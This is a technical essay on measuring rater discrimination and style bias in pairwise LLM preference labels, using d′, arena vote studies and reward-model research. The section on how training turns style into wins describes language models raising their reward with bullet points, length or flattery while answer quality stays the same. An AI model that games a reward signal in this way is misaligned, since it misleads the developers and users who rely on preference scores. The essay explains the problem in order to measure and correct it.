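The most detailed recent analysis is *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), which examined 137,293 votes between 116 models on Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. With no other feature in the regression, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 27.0% higher odds of winning. This fell to 19.0% when the regression included the other formatting features, and to 11.0% when it also included length and measures of language. An 11.0% increase in odds would raise a 50% chance of winning to 52.6%. Length itself was associated with 8.3% higher odds. Bold text, lists and length tend to occur together, so the effect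 attributed to each depends on which others the analyst includes.

Even modest style coefficients can change a model's rank by many places when many models have similar scores. On Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th.

### What the regression cannot remove

An adjustment for length also removes any quality that comes with length. If an extra hundred words raises an answer's score by 0.1 because it improves the answer and by another 0.1 because raters like longer answers, the regression estimates a single effect of 0.2. Subtracting all of it penalizes a model for being thorough. Li and colleagues give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. Arena acknowledges the same problem with sentiment, since a positive tone may go with better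 answers.

In the French votes, longer answers seem to win partly because they are better. Among answers shorter than the median, one standard deviation of extra length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among longer answers. We would expect this if short answers often leave out something useful and long ones rarely do. A fixed preference for length would have a more even effect, although raters getting tired of long answers could also explain the difference.

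If style control removed only bias, the adjusted ranking should agree better with tests that have right answers. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven such benchmarks. The correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after adjusting for everything. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, but each drop was small enough to be due to chance. This is weak evidence against the adjustment, because coding and science tests measure only part of what people ask models to do in an arena. Still, the results don't justify calling the adjusted ranking a purer measure of ability.

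Adding a reference standard to the regression solves only part of the problem, because the variable x records which response is better but not by how much. If long answers win by wider quality margins, the regression still attributes the extra margin to length. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that only an experiment that varies presentation while holding content fixed can separate style bias from discrimination.

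### Confident tone and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind on confidence, reported in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They gave models a hidden instruction to sound either authoritative or cautious. One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of 1,500 outputs, a second marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness. As a reference standard, the researchers also marked errors themselves in 300 examples for each error type.

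Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found, and the gap was larger for assertive outputs and smaller for cautious ones. They reported more errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores, with a coefficient of 0.68.

The instruction changed more than tone. Cautious outputs tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong, and the models refused 24% of requests instead of 3.5%. Hosking and colleagues addressed most of this problem by excluding refusals and comparing the crowdworkers' marks with their own. But the correlation of 0.68 could still arise because better answers sound more confident.

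Marking an error is a yes/no task, so assertive writing could have lowered discrimination by making errors harder to notice, or shifted the threshold by making crowdworkers want more evidence before marking one. The published error rates combine hits with false alarms, so they can't separate these effects. In a preference task, either effect would lead raters to prefer assertive answers too often. Only pairs matched for style, with both answers assertive or both cautious, would show whether discrimination (d) had fallen.

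### Length

The follow-up to the legal study by Yang and colleagues comes closest to a crossed design with human raters. They kept each excellent draft and had the same language model write a new version of the weaker one. The new version was longer than the excellent draft by about as much as the old one had been shorter. The rate at which the lawyers preferred the excellent draft fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

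Treating the two rounds as the halves of a crossed design gives a discrimination d of 0.26 and a style bias s of 0.49 (computed here). The original 70.3% alone converts to a d′ of 0.75, so most of the lawyers' apparent discrimination was associated with length. Yang and colleagues use a simpler calculation in percentage points and similarly link about 66% of the lawyers' original advantage over chance to length. The study had only 12 lawyers, and the 95% interval for that share runs from about 44% to 94%.

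Some of the 0.49 may reflect real quality, because a model asked for more words is likely to add analysis as well as padding. Simple word counting also doesn't easily explain the original data, in which the lawyers chose the better draft 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest difference in length and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest. They may have responded to which draft was longer but not to how much longer it was, or the longest drafts may have been worse.

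With natural responses, people and AI judges both tend to pick the longer one. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov and colleagues found that people chose the longer response in 60.2% of comparisons and the twelve AI judges in 64.9%. When judging overall quality, people and AI judges differed by only 0.2 percentage points in how often they chose the longer response if the lengths were within 25% of each other, but the AI judges chose it 9.1 points more often if it was at least twice as long. These figures can't be split into d and s, because the longer responses also had different content and the only standard for which response was better is the annotators' preference.

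Newer judges tend to reject longer answers when the extra words are pure padding. Lukassen and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo pad either the better or the worse of two correct answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored the padded answers, but all five of the 2026 language models tended to reject them, strongly enough to count as biased when the better answer was padded. A benchmark that pads only the worse answer would miss this bias, because rejecting the padded answer would look like good judgment. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since a judge may favor longer answers for what they add and still penalize repetition.

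### Lists, flattery and citations

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features by having GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time. A flattering answer to a question about exercise, for instance, began "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" The model then rewrote each exaggerated answer to remove the feature, so that both versions contained traces of rewriting. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided.

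If the two versions have the same content, d is zero and the share of choices for the exaggerated version is Φ(s/√2). People chose the flattering version about half the time, which gives an s of about zero. The AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75–85% of the time, which gives an s of roughly 1.0 to 1.5 (computed here). Across the five features, exaggeration correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and positively with a reward model's choices (0.36).

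The models preferred answers with a list structure 89.5% of the time, but the reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs, evidently because people liked the lists too. For jargon and vague claims, the reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority on more than half of the pairs.

An AI judge has much less random noise than a person. If two versions have the same content, a nearly noiseless judge with a tiny bias toward flattery will choose the flattering one almost every time. An s of 1.5 therefore shows that the bias is consistent from pair to pair, but not that flattery could outweigh a factual error. To test that, we would have to add flattery to the worse answer.

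Lukassen and colleagues separated style bias from discrimination by adding a fake book, web address or quotation to either the better or the worse response, as judged by the original dataset's preference labels. The median typed decision model was right on 66% of the unaltered pairs. Accuracy rose to 81% when the worse response had the citation and fell to 41% when the better one did. These figures give a d of 0.46 and an s of −0.78 (computed here), so a citation reduced preference for a response more than better quality increased it. The equations also predict 63% accuracy with no citation, close to the observed 66%, which suggests that adding style to the evidence is a reasonable approximation here.

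Some of the citations were implausible, so rejecting them may have been sensible. The same study found an even larger effect of emotional tone. Rewriting the better answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful cut the accuracy of a typical typed decision model from 99% to 42%. But the better answers in that set were designed to be the clearer ones, and an angry explanation of a math problem may well be less clear. The researchers note that some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others almost none, and that only human judgments of the same texts could show whether the rewriting had made some answers worse.

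### Is style a bias or part of what people want?

People who defend style as a real preference have good evidence that users care about it. Li and colleagues say of human preference that "it's not just what you say, but how you say it". In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length had the most weight in people's ratings of AI responses, although a survey of their priorities never mentioned it. In free-form feedback, 24% of participants asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, and 7% asked for shorter ones. People who asked for brevity in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. If length merely fooled people, their requests would be unlikely to predict how much it affected their ratings.

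*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents the clearest version of the opposing view. It divides the attributes of an answer into causal ones, such as factuality and relevance, and spurious ones, such as length and formatting, and assumes that the true reward depends only on the causal ones. In practice, a language model lists the causal attributes for each question, so its list serves as the reference standard.

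The labels alone can't settle this disagreement. The rater in the example was right on 88% of pairs when the better response had bullet points and 60% when the worse one did. If the standard is an answer key that ignores formatting, d is 1.01 and the s of 0.65 is all style bias. If the standard is usefulness to a busy reader, and bullet points add 0.65 to a response's quality, the true quality gap is 1.66 in the first set of pairs and 0.36 in the second, and the rater has no style bias. Both interpretations predict the same choices, so a larger sample would not distinguish them.

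The two camps are therefore partly arguing about which standard to use, and the choice should depend on the feature and the purpose. A confident tone deserves no credit when an answer key shows that the answer is wrong. Headings may deserve some credit in a long set of instructions, and researchers could test that by timing how quickly readers find what they need. A real citation lets a clinician check a claim, but an invented one is worse than none, so researchers can't tell whether citations are a style or a merit by recording only whether an answer has them.

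The right standard also depends on the audience. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) compared GPT-5.1's choices with those of Reddit users on questions about academic life. The users generally preferred concise, informal replies, while GPT-5.1 preferred longer, more formal ones. Across academic and legal questions, the two agreed only about 30% of the time, compared with about 70% on general conversations. A team that used either set of preferences as its standard would find a strong style bias in the other.

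It seems best to fix the standard before collecting labels and to say which features it gives credit for. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side when people can reasonably disagree about a feature, as with length.

### How training turns style into wins

When raters like bullet points, a language model trained on their labels can raise its reward by improving its answers or by adding bullet points, and adding bullet points is usually much easier.

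Suppose a developer trains a model on labels from raters with a d of 1.01 and an s of 0.65. The new model's answers are the same quality as the old one's, but all of them have bullet points. The new model's expected win rate against the old one is Φ(0.65/√2), or 68%. Even if its answers were worse by 0.3 on the same scale, it would still win 60% of the time. Retesting the raters with crossed pairs would still give a d of 1.01, so the higher win rate reflects no improvement in the answers or in the raters' judgment. Once both models in a comparison use bullet points, the advantage disappears, and getting the same gain from the next round of training requires a more exaggerated style or a new one.

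A reward model can also strengthen the style bias in its training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the training data of the reward models they tested, and found that when only one response had a list structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The models favored lists much more often, in 89.5% of the rewritten pairs, although the two figures come from different kinds of pair. Random noise in people's choices hides part of their preference for lists, but a reward model gives the same response the same score every time, and reinforcement learning can exploit even a small difference in score. Training data can also favor other features. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a public dataset, reports that the training data for its English reward model favors longer responses.

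Some evidence suggests that training raises style more than quality. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same rated quality. They call this evidence preliminary because the models also differed in other ways. *Style Outweighs Substance* examined methods for training on preferences and found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. A developer who relied on those judges' win rates could therefore see progress that does not show up in the other measures.

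One remedy is to add training pairs that break the link between style and reward. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the exaggerated version was marked as worse. This reduced the average difference between how often reward models and people preferred the exaggerated versions from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, while maintaining overall performance on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The method works well for vague claims, which people don't want, but marking lists as worse would train a model to avoid something that most people in the study preferred.

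Srivastava and colleagues use ties instead. They pair two answers with an unrelated question, so that neither is relevant and any remaining difference should not affect the score, and train the reward model to rate them equally. They combine these ties with pairs that differ in a causal attribute such as factuality, and report gains of up to 5.4% in average accuracy on RewardBench. That accuracy reflects both d and s, in a proportion that depends on the test pairs. To check that the remedy worked, a developer could test the reward model on crossed pairs before and after training and see whether s fell without d falling too.

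## When does the conversion to d′ go wrong?

Even with position and style controlled, d′ can be wrong because raters don't choose the way the formula assumes. The formula treats each label as a comparison of two independent, equally noisy impressions, made with the same care on equally difficult pairs, with no option to call a tie. None of these assumptions can be checked from a single percentage. The errors range from a few percent to over 40%, and they can make d′ too high or too low.

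### Do people compare the two responses?

The formula underestimates d′ when raters choose without comparing the two responses. A rater might read only the first response and pick it if it seems good enough, or judge each response acceptable or not and guess if both get the same verdict. Either way, the share of correct choices is at most Φ(d′/2), the maximum for a yes/no task. A rater with a d′ of 1 would be right on 69% of pairs at best, instead of 76%, and the formula would turn 69% into a d′ of 0.71.

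The laboratory evidence on this is mixed. In *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures*, Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney (2008) reanalyzed seventeen experiments from three laboratories in which people saw two stimuli in succession. They also ran their own experiment, which compared forced choice with two successive yes/no judgments at the same timing. They found little evidence that forced choice is free of bias, or that the structure of the task leaves people's sensitivity unchanged. Their own experiment also led them to reject the √2 gain that the theory predicts for forced choice over yes/no tasks. According to Langley, detection studies confirm the √2 prediction, but it sometimes fails when people have to tell two stimuli apart, which is closer to what raters do. If it fails for raters too, a d′ from preference labels and a d′ from thumbs-up ratings are not on the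 same scale, even after the usual correction.

Pritchett and Murray (2015) tested this more directly in *Classification images reveal decision variables and strategies in forced choice tasks*. They added random noise to images and used thousands of choices to work out which parts of the image each observer relied on. They then estimated the evidence from each stimulus on each trial and mapped how observers chose for every combination of the two. Three observers saw a black disk and a white disk one after the other and had to say which came first. Their choices fitted a simple comparison, with no sign of a range in which they guessed. Nine others had to pick the brighter of two disks shown side by side. They also compared the disks, but less reliably when the evidence from both was weak. A rater might likewise find it harder to rank two poor answers than two good ones with the same gap in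 quality. If so, no single d′ would describe both pairs.

The most favorable result comes from memory research. In an earlier eye-tracking study, people had often chosen between two words without looking at the one on the right. Kellen, Singmann and colleagues (2018), in *Assumption Violations in Forced-Choice Recognition Judgments*, looked for the same shortcut in data from 63 people who had studied a list of words. On some trials they rated a single word as old or new, and on others they picked the old word from a pair. Standard theory predicted the forced choices well from the single-word ratings, even though impressions of old words were noisier than those of new ones. With unequal noise, the formula returns the gap divided by the square root of the average variance. Allowing for trials on which people judged only the left-hand word hardly improved the fit. Simulations showed that the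 researchers would almost certainly have detected this shortcut if everyone had used it on a fifth of the trials.

A rater comparing two long answers, though, has much more reason to skim one than a rater comparing two words, which takes only a moment. The lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues took less than half as long to compare two drafts as to score one.

### Noise that both responses share

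Adding the two variances in the derivation was right only if the rater's errors on the two responses are independent. They may not be. A rater who misunderstands the question may overrate both answers, and the shared part of the error cancels when the rater compares them. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the difference is 2(1 − ρ) instead of 2, so

√2 × z(proportion correct) = d′ / √(1 − ρ)

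When ρ is 0.5, a rater whose d′ is 1 gets 84% of pairs right, and the formula returns 1.41. That estimate correctly predicts the rater's accuracy on similar pairs, but it overstates how well the rater would judge single responses or pairs whose responses have less in common.

The largest test of this idea, *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), uses Chatbot Arena data to check whether votes between related models are more decisive than Bradley–Terry predicts. Bradley–Terry gives each model a single score, so two models' results against other opponents determine how often one should beat the other. Based on those results, Llama 3 70B should have won 60.3% of its 7,797 votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but it won 64.7%.

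The researchers multiplied the gap between two models' scores by a factor k that depended on how the models were related, and set k to 1 for unrelated models. They estimated k from 1.14 million votes on 2,650 pairs of models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024, leaving out ties.

| Relation between the models | k (95% interval) | Implied ρ, if 0 for unrelated pairs | Implied ρ, if 0.3 for unrelated pairs |
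|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 (1.20–1.76) | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 (1.14–1.34) | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Other models from one lab | 1.12 (1.01–1.19) | 0.20 | 0.44 |

In votes between two versions of a model, the log-odds of a win are thus 1.37 times what Bradley–Terry predicts, which raises an expected win rate of 70% to 76%. Choice theorists have known of this pattern since the 1960s. People who choose between two recordings of the same piece of music compare them on the few details that differ, so the better recording wins more reliably than its general appeal would suggest. Thurstone's model produces the same pattern if near-copies share most of their noise. Then k equals √((1 − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between the noise in the two near-copies and ρ₀ is the correlation for unrelated pairs. The correlations in the table are approximate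 because Bakshi and colleagues estimated k with the logistic curve.

The result held in most checks. Giving each model a new score every week, in case models or voters had changed over time, left the factor for versions at 1.36. Unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a factor of 0.99, so the launch period doesn't explain the result either. A check that didn't fit k compared the log-odds in direct votes with those implied by shared opponents. The direct log-odds were 1.28 times as large for versions and 0.99 times as large for unrelated models.

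The treatment of ties had a larger effect. The factor for versions fell to 1.21 in a model that kept every tie, including votes that both answers were bad, and to 1.19 when ties counted as half a win. About 136,000 newer votes, from 2025, gave factors of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. Together these factors clearly differ from 1, but there is too little data to show that each one does on its own.

Correlated noise is only one possible explanation. Related models may do well and badly on the same prompts, or voters may disagree about traits that related models share. Bakshi and colleagues looked into this by asking four language models to pick the best of three answers. When choices were pooled over all prompts, adding a near-copy of one answer took votes mostly from the original, as expected if noise is correlated. Within single prompts, the average effect was less than a third as large and could have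 been zero, which suggests that some of the pooled effect comes from differences between prompts.

The closest thing to a direct measurement of ρ comes from PRISM, where 1,396 people rated up to four answers on one screen. After the researchers adjusted for each model's average rating, ratings of two versions of the same model correlated at 0.50, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models. If shared noise caused all of this correlation, the formula would overstate d′ by 41% for two versions of the same model and by 8% for unrelated models (computed here). But some of the correlation must reflect real quality, since two versions of a model probably do well on the same questions.

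These results don't show that reward models have the same problem, because Arena gives a model one score across all prompts, whereas a reward model scores one answer to one prompt. Two answers sampled from the same model are closely related, so the effect might also occur in reward models, but Bakshi and colleagues present this only as a hypothesis. They tested it on 177,467 human comparisons of summaries and call the test inconclusive. Choices between two summaries from the same model had a k of 1.17 overall, but 1.02 in the training portion of the data alone. Choices were also less decisive for similar summaries, the opposite of the Arena result.

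If the effect carries over, it matters for planted-error tests, where both answers often come from one model. Findeis and colleagues' annotators had a d′ of 1.04 on such pairs, which would correspond to 0.76 on the single-response scale if the correlation were 0.47 (computed here).

### Why pairwise labels can't reveal the correlation

We can't correct for shared noise using the labels alone, because a d′ of 1 with a ρ of 0.5 predicts the same 84% preference rate as a d′ of 1.41 with independent noise. Comparing more responses doesn't solve the problem. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues prove in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) that with three or more options and normally distributed noise, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations give exactly the same pairwise percentages.

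In the simplest case, all the responses are equally good on average, and every pair splits 50–50 whatever the correlations are. But Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also prove that choices of the best of three responses are enough to recover the correlations, up to an arbitrary zero point and scale. Suppose responses A and B share noise with a correlation of 0.5, while C's noise is independent. When raters pick the best of the three, C wins 38% of the time instead of 33%, because A and B tend to do well on the same occasions and split those wins.

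Bakshi and colleagues got around the limit by using outside information. They classified the models by family before looking at any votes, then estimated how much more decisive the votes were for each kind of related pair than for unrelated pairs. This gives ratios between kinds of pair, but the absolute correlations still depend on what we assume about unrelated models, so the table has two columns for them.

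Noise levels can be as hard to recover as correlations. Katkov, Tsodyks and Sagi (2006) showed that in some laboratory forced-choice tasks, small sampling errors lead to a wide range of estimates for the average internal responses and the noise around them. This happens, for example, when the noise is the same at every stimulus strength, as the standard formula assumes. They suggest adding noise to the stimuli or having people judge one stimulus at a time. The plain d′ avoids this difficulty by fixing the noise at 1 instead of estimating it.

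### Mixing easy and hard pairs

Computing one d′ for a whole batch treats every pair as equally hard. Suppose that in half of the pairs the rater can't tell the responses apart (a d′ of 0), and in the other half the difference is obvious (a d′ of 3). The rater is right on 50% of the hard pairs and 98% of the easy ones, or 74% overall. The formula converts 74% to a d′ of 0.92, although the average over the pairs is 1.5. If every pair had a d′ of 1.5, the rater would be right on 86%.

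The estimate is too low because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. A pair with a d′ of 3 is already almost certain to get the right label, so making it even easier adds almost nothing to the percentage. The error is small when d′ varies less across pairs. If half the pairs have a d′ of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, the formula gives 0.94 instead of the true average of 1.

The gaps between answers probably vary a good deal within real batches. Among the Arena model pairs that Lee examined, a tenth had margins below 0.082, a quarter below 0.190 and half below 0.321. These margins correspond to gaps of 0.29, 0.70 and 1.30 on the d′ scale (computed here). Because these gaps are averages over many prompts, the gaps between individual answers must vary more.

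If d′ comes from an agreement rate instead, mixed difficulty also inflates the accuracy estimate, which offsets some of the error. Two raters with independent errors would agree on 73% of the half-easy, half-hard batch, which gives a d′ of 1.42, close to the average of 1.5.

Pairs can also be hard for different reasons. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes pairs that are "hard because close", where the two answers are about equally good, from pairs that are "hard because hidden", where one answer has a serious flaw that few raters notice. In both cases the votes split nearly evenly, and a reward model learns that the answers are about equal. The hidden flaws matter more for safety, since the labels should penalize fluent answers that mislead people.

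In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice are the true difference in quality multiplied by the rater's attention to that pair, plus any default lean. Because attention can differ from pair to pair, the same labels fit many combinations of quality, attention and lean, and collecting more labels doesn't show which combination is correct.

Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. Suppose answer A is better than B, which is better than C. The difference between B and C is easy to see, so 88% of raters prefer B. A's advantage over each of the others is harder to notice, so only 60% prefer A. A wins both of its comparisons, but Bradley–Terry gives B the highest score because B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. Xing also found inconsistencies in Chatbot Arena votes, beyond sampling noise, that no single set of scores can reproduce. But limited attention may not be the cause,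 because it would make near-copies hard to tell apart, and Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between near-copies were unusually decisive.

A reference standard helps when an answer has a hidden flaw, because it identifies the better answer even if the raters miss the flaw. Low accuracy is then a sign of poor discrimination when one answer contains a serious planted error, but it is expected when the two answers are nearly equal.

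### Random answers

Raters sometimes click without reading or press the wrong button. Psychologists call these trials lapses. If a rater answers 10% of pairs at random, half of those answers will be right by luck, so accuracy can't exceed 95% and the measured d′ can't exceed 2.33. The table shows how lapses change the measured value.

| True d′ | 5% random answers | 10% random answers | 20% random answers |
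|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 1.81 | 1.66 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 2.46 | 2.14 | 1.71 |

Lapses lower the estimate of d′ most for good raters, because nearly every random answer that turns out wrong replaces one that would have been right. The values of d′ found for human raters so far are mostly around 1 or lower, and at those values a lapse rate of 10% lowers the estimate by about an eighth.

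In PRISM, Bakshi and colleagues fitted a lapse rate of 12% to people's choices among two to four answers. For their four AI judges, the rate ranged from 0% to 7%. These estimates depend on what else the model includes. GPT-4.1 nano strongly favored whichever answer came first. Treating this bias as random answering gave a lapse rate of 48%, but adding position bias to the model reduced it to 4%.

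Lapses are also easy to confuse with hard pairs. A rater who clicks at random on half of a batch of easy pairs gets the same 74% as the attentive rater with the half-easy, half-hard batch. To tell them apart, a labeling team can include some pairs that nobody who reads them should get wrong. A rater who is right on 95% of those is probably answering about 10% at random. For a lapse rate of ε, the corrected accuracy is

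(proportion correct − ε/2) / (1 − ε)

If raters choose correctly on 75% of pairs and lapse on 10%, correcting for lapses raises accuracy to 78% and d′ from 0.95 to 1.08. The correction assumes that raters lapse equally often on all pairs. If they recognize the easy pairs as a test, or get tired toward the end of long answers, they will lapse more often on ordinary pairs than on the easy ones.

### Dropping ties

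The formula also has no place for a tie. Suppose a rater with a d′ of 1 calls a tie whenever the two impressions are close. The rater picks the better response in 55% of pairs, picks the worse one in 10% and calls 35% ties. The result depends heavily on what the analyst does with the ties:

| Treatment of ties | Proportion correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 85% | 1.44 |
| Split them evenly | 72.5% | 0.85 |
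| Use the indecision formula | Not needed | 1.00 |

Dropping ties overstates d′ by 44% here, and a tie rate of 35% is realistic. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that 30–40% of votes were draws in three sets of Arena data, which total about 160,000 votes.

But the indecision formula is right only if raters call a tie because they can't decide, and Tang and colleagues found that draws often have more to do with the question than with indecision. They had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 user queries for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest queries and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, probably because both models gave the same correct answer. The gap between the two models' ratings hardly mattered. Draws were only 4% to 11% less likely even in the tenth of votes where that gap was largest.

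Most rating systems treat a draw as evidence that two models are equal and move their ratings closer together. When Tang and colleagues skipped those updates, predictions of later votes became 0.5% to 3.0% more accurate in relative terms, depending on the rating system, even though those votes still included draws. Skipping the same number of updates at random made no difference.

Other studies have found that the frequency of ties depends on which models are compared. Lee reports that ties are concentrated among closely matched models. Bakshi and colleagues found that 44% of votes between versions of the same model were ties, compared with 35% for unrelated models, and that most of this difference remained among pairs with similar gaps in score. Similar answers may therefore produce ties more often than equal ability does.

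A pair belongs in the d′ analysis only if one response is better by the reference standard. If two answers to an easy question are both correct, neither is the target, and analysts can remove the pair without harm. If one answer contains a planted error and the rater calls a tie, the rater has failed to notice the error, and dropping the pair hides that failure. Analysts should therefore use the reference standard, never the rater's answer, to decide which pairs to remove.

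### What to report alongside d′

A reader can check most of these assumptions, or at least estimate the damage, if a study reports:

- the reference standard, and whether the same model wrote both responses in a pair;
- the number of right choices, wrong choices and ties, separately for each position of the better response;
- accuracy on easy and hard pairs, sorted by something other than the same raters' choices;
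- accuracy on pairs that no attentive rater should get wrong;
- the convention for d′ and its confidence interval.

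## Why can pairwise labels not show how lenient a rater is?

Even with everything on that list, readers wouldn't know how good a response has to be before the raters accept it. Collecting more pairs wouldn't help, because a rater's approval threshold doesn't affect which of two responses they choose.

### The threshold cancels

Suppose a rater judges each response by how far it clears their approval threshold, *a*. The first response clears it by x₁ − a and the second by x₂ − a, where x₁ and x₂ are the rater's impressions. The rater picks the response with the larger margin, so the choice depends on

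(x₁ − a) − (x₂ − a) = x₁ − x₂

Raising the threshold *a* lowers both margins equally, so the rater still picks the same response. This holds for every pair, not just on average, and doesn't require normal distributions or equal noise. A rater with a position bias compares x₁ − x₂ with a nonzero cutoff, but *a* still has no effect.

Suppose two raters both have a d′ of 1, with bad responses averaging 0 and good ones averaging 1. The strict rater has a threshold of 0.5 and approves 69% of good responses and 31% of bad ones. The lenient rater has a threshold of −0.5 and approves 93% of good responses and 69% of bad ones. Both choose the better response in 76% of pairs, and if they had the same impression of each response, their labels would match on every pair. But the strict rater would reject both responses in 21% of pairs, and the lenient rater in only 2%.

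A rater may also be lenient by seeing more merit in every response. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe annotators who each add a personal bias to the value of a response and pick the higher total. If an annotator adds the same amount to both responses, this bias cancels just as the threshold does. In psychology, *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings* (2004) describes this problem as common to all comparative methods, since people can prefer one item to another without finding either attractive.

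Raising the stakes doesn't reveal the threshold either. Landy derives the threshold that gives the highest expected payoff. When good and bad responses are equally common, it is

best threshold = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

where β is the cost of approving a bad response divided by the cost of rejecting a good one. Suppose raters with a d′ of 1 consider it four times as bad to approve wrong medical advice as to reject sound advice. Their threshold should rise from 0.5 to 1.89, and they would approve only 19% of good responses and 3% of bad ones. In a pairwise task, they would still pick whichever response seemed better and still be right 76% of the time. A developer who tells raters to be strict about medical advice therefore can't check from pairwise labels whether they complied, unless the instruction also changes what they look for.

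The proof assumes that raters compare the two responses. If they instead judge each response separately and guess when the verdicts match, the strict rater is right on 69% of pairs and the lenient one on 62%. The threshold then affects accuracy, but we still can't recover it from the labels, because an unbiased rater who compares the responses and has a d′ of 0.44 would also be right on 62% of pairs.

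### Two meanings of "criterion"

Psychologists call both the position criterion and the approval threshold a "criterion", and they call a shift in either "bias". The same formula, −½[z(H) + z(F)], applies to both. In yes/no data, H and F are the shares of good and bad responses that the rater approves. The formula gives 0 for the strict rater and −1 for the lenient one, measured from the midpoint between the average good and bad response. In pairwise data, H and F are rates of choosing the first response, and the formula gives 0 for both raters if neither has a position bias.

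| | Approval threshold | Position criterion |
|---|---|---|
| What the rater compares with it | The impression of one response | The difference between two impressions |
| Effect of a lower value | The rater accepts more responses | The rater picks the first response more often |
| Data that reveal it | Verdicts on single responses | Choices scored separately by position |
| Does averaging over both orders cancel its effect? | No | Yes, at least on average |

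A position criterion of zero therefore doesn't mean that a rater has a moderate standard for approval. Both strict and lenient raters can favor either the first response or the second.

Leniency can look like position bias if a rater takes a shortcut. Suppose the lenient rater reads only the first response, picks it if it is acceptable, and otherwise picks the second one unread. This rater chooses the first response 93% of the time when it is better and 69% of the time when it is worse. The formula gives a position criterion of −1, so an analyst would report a strong bias toward the first response. The strict rater, using the same shortcut, would appear to have no position bias. An analyst could detect the shortcut from reading times for the second response, but not from the labels alone.

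### What pairwise accuracy does tell us

Pairwise accuracy still tells us a good deal about how these raters would judge single responses. By the area theorem, it equals the area under the ROC curve, and if the two evidence curves are normal and equally wide, that area determines the whole ROC curve. It doesn't determine where on the curve a rater sits. All the raters in this table have a d′ of 1:

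| Approval threshold | Good responses approved | Bad responses approved | Better response chosen in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 31% | 7% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 76% |
| −0.5 | 93% | 69% | 76% |
| −1.5 | 99% | 93% | 76% |

The curve limits what any threshold can achieve. Raters with a d′ of 1 who approve 90% of good responses will also approve 61% of bad ones, and telling them to be stricter or more lenient can't improve that trade-off. With a d′ of 2, they would approve only 24% of bad responses. A team can therefore use pairwise accuracy to rule out an unrealistic target for a review process, but not to predict how the reviewers will behave.

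These limits depend on the two curves having equal width. If impressions of good responses vary one and a half times as much as impressions of bad ones, the same 76% accuracy corresponds to a different ROC curve. A rater who approves 10% of bad responses would then approve 50% of good ones, compared with 39% if the widths were equal.

Moving the threshold moves a rater along the curve but doesn't change pairwise accuracy. If raters really compare the two answers, greater strictness can't explain a fall in accuracy on comparable pairs from 76% to 70%. Raters may also have become much stricter even if accuracy stays at 76%. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found a similar pattern on Chatbot Arena. Voters increasingly rejected both answers from the same unchanged models, while the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat in 2024.

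### Why zero means nothing on a reward scale

Reward models trained on pairwise labels have the same gap. Since Bradley–Terry depends only on the difference between two scores, we can add any function of the prompt, f(x), to both without changing its predictions:

[r(x, y₁) + f(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + f(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

Here x is the prompt, and y₁ and y₂ are the two answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on preferences without a separate reward model, calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by such a shift.

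The shift can be different for every prompt. In the earlier example, the correct Ramaphosa answer scored 1.5 and the wrong Zuma answer −0.5. We could subtract 5 from both and add 5 to the scores of the two goldfish poems, and the model would fit the labels equally well. The correct answer would then score −3.5, far below both poems. The labels therefore don't determine the sign of a score or how scores compare between prompts.

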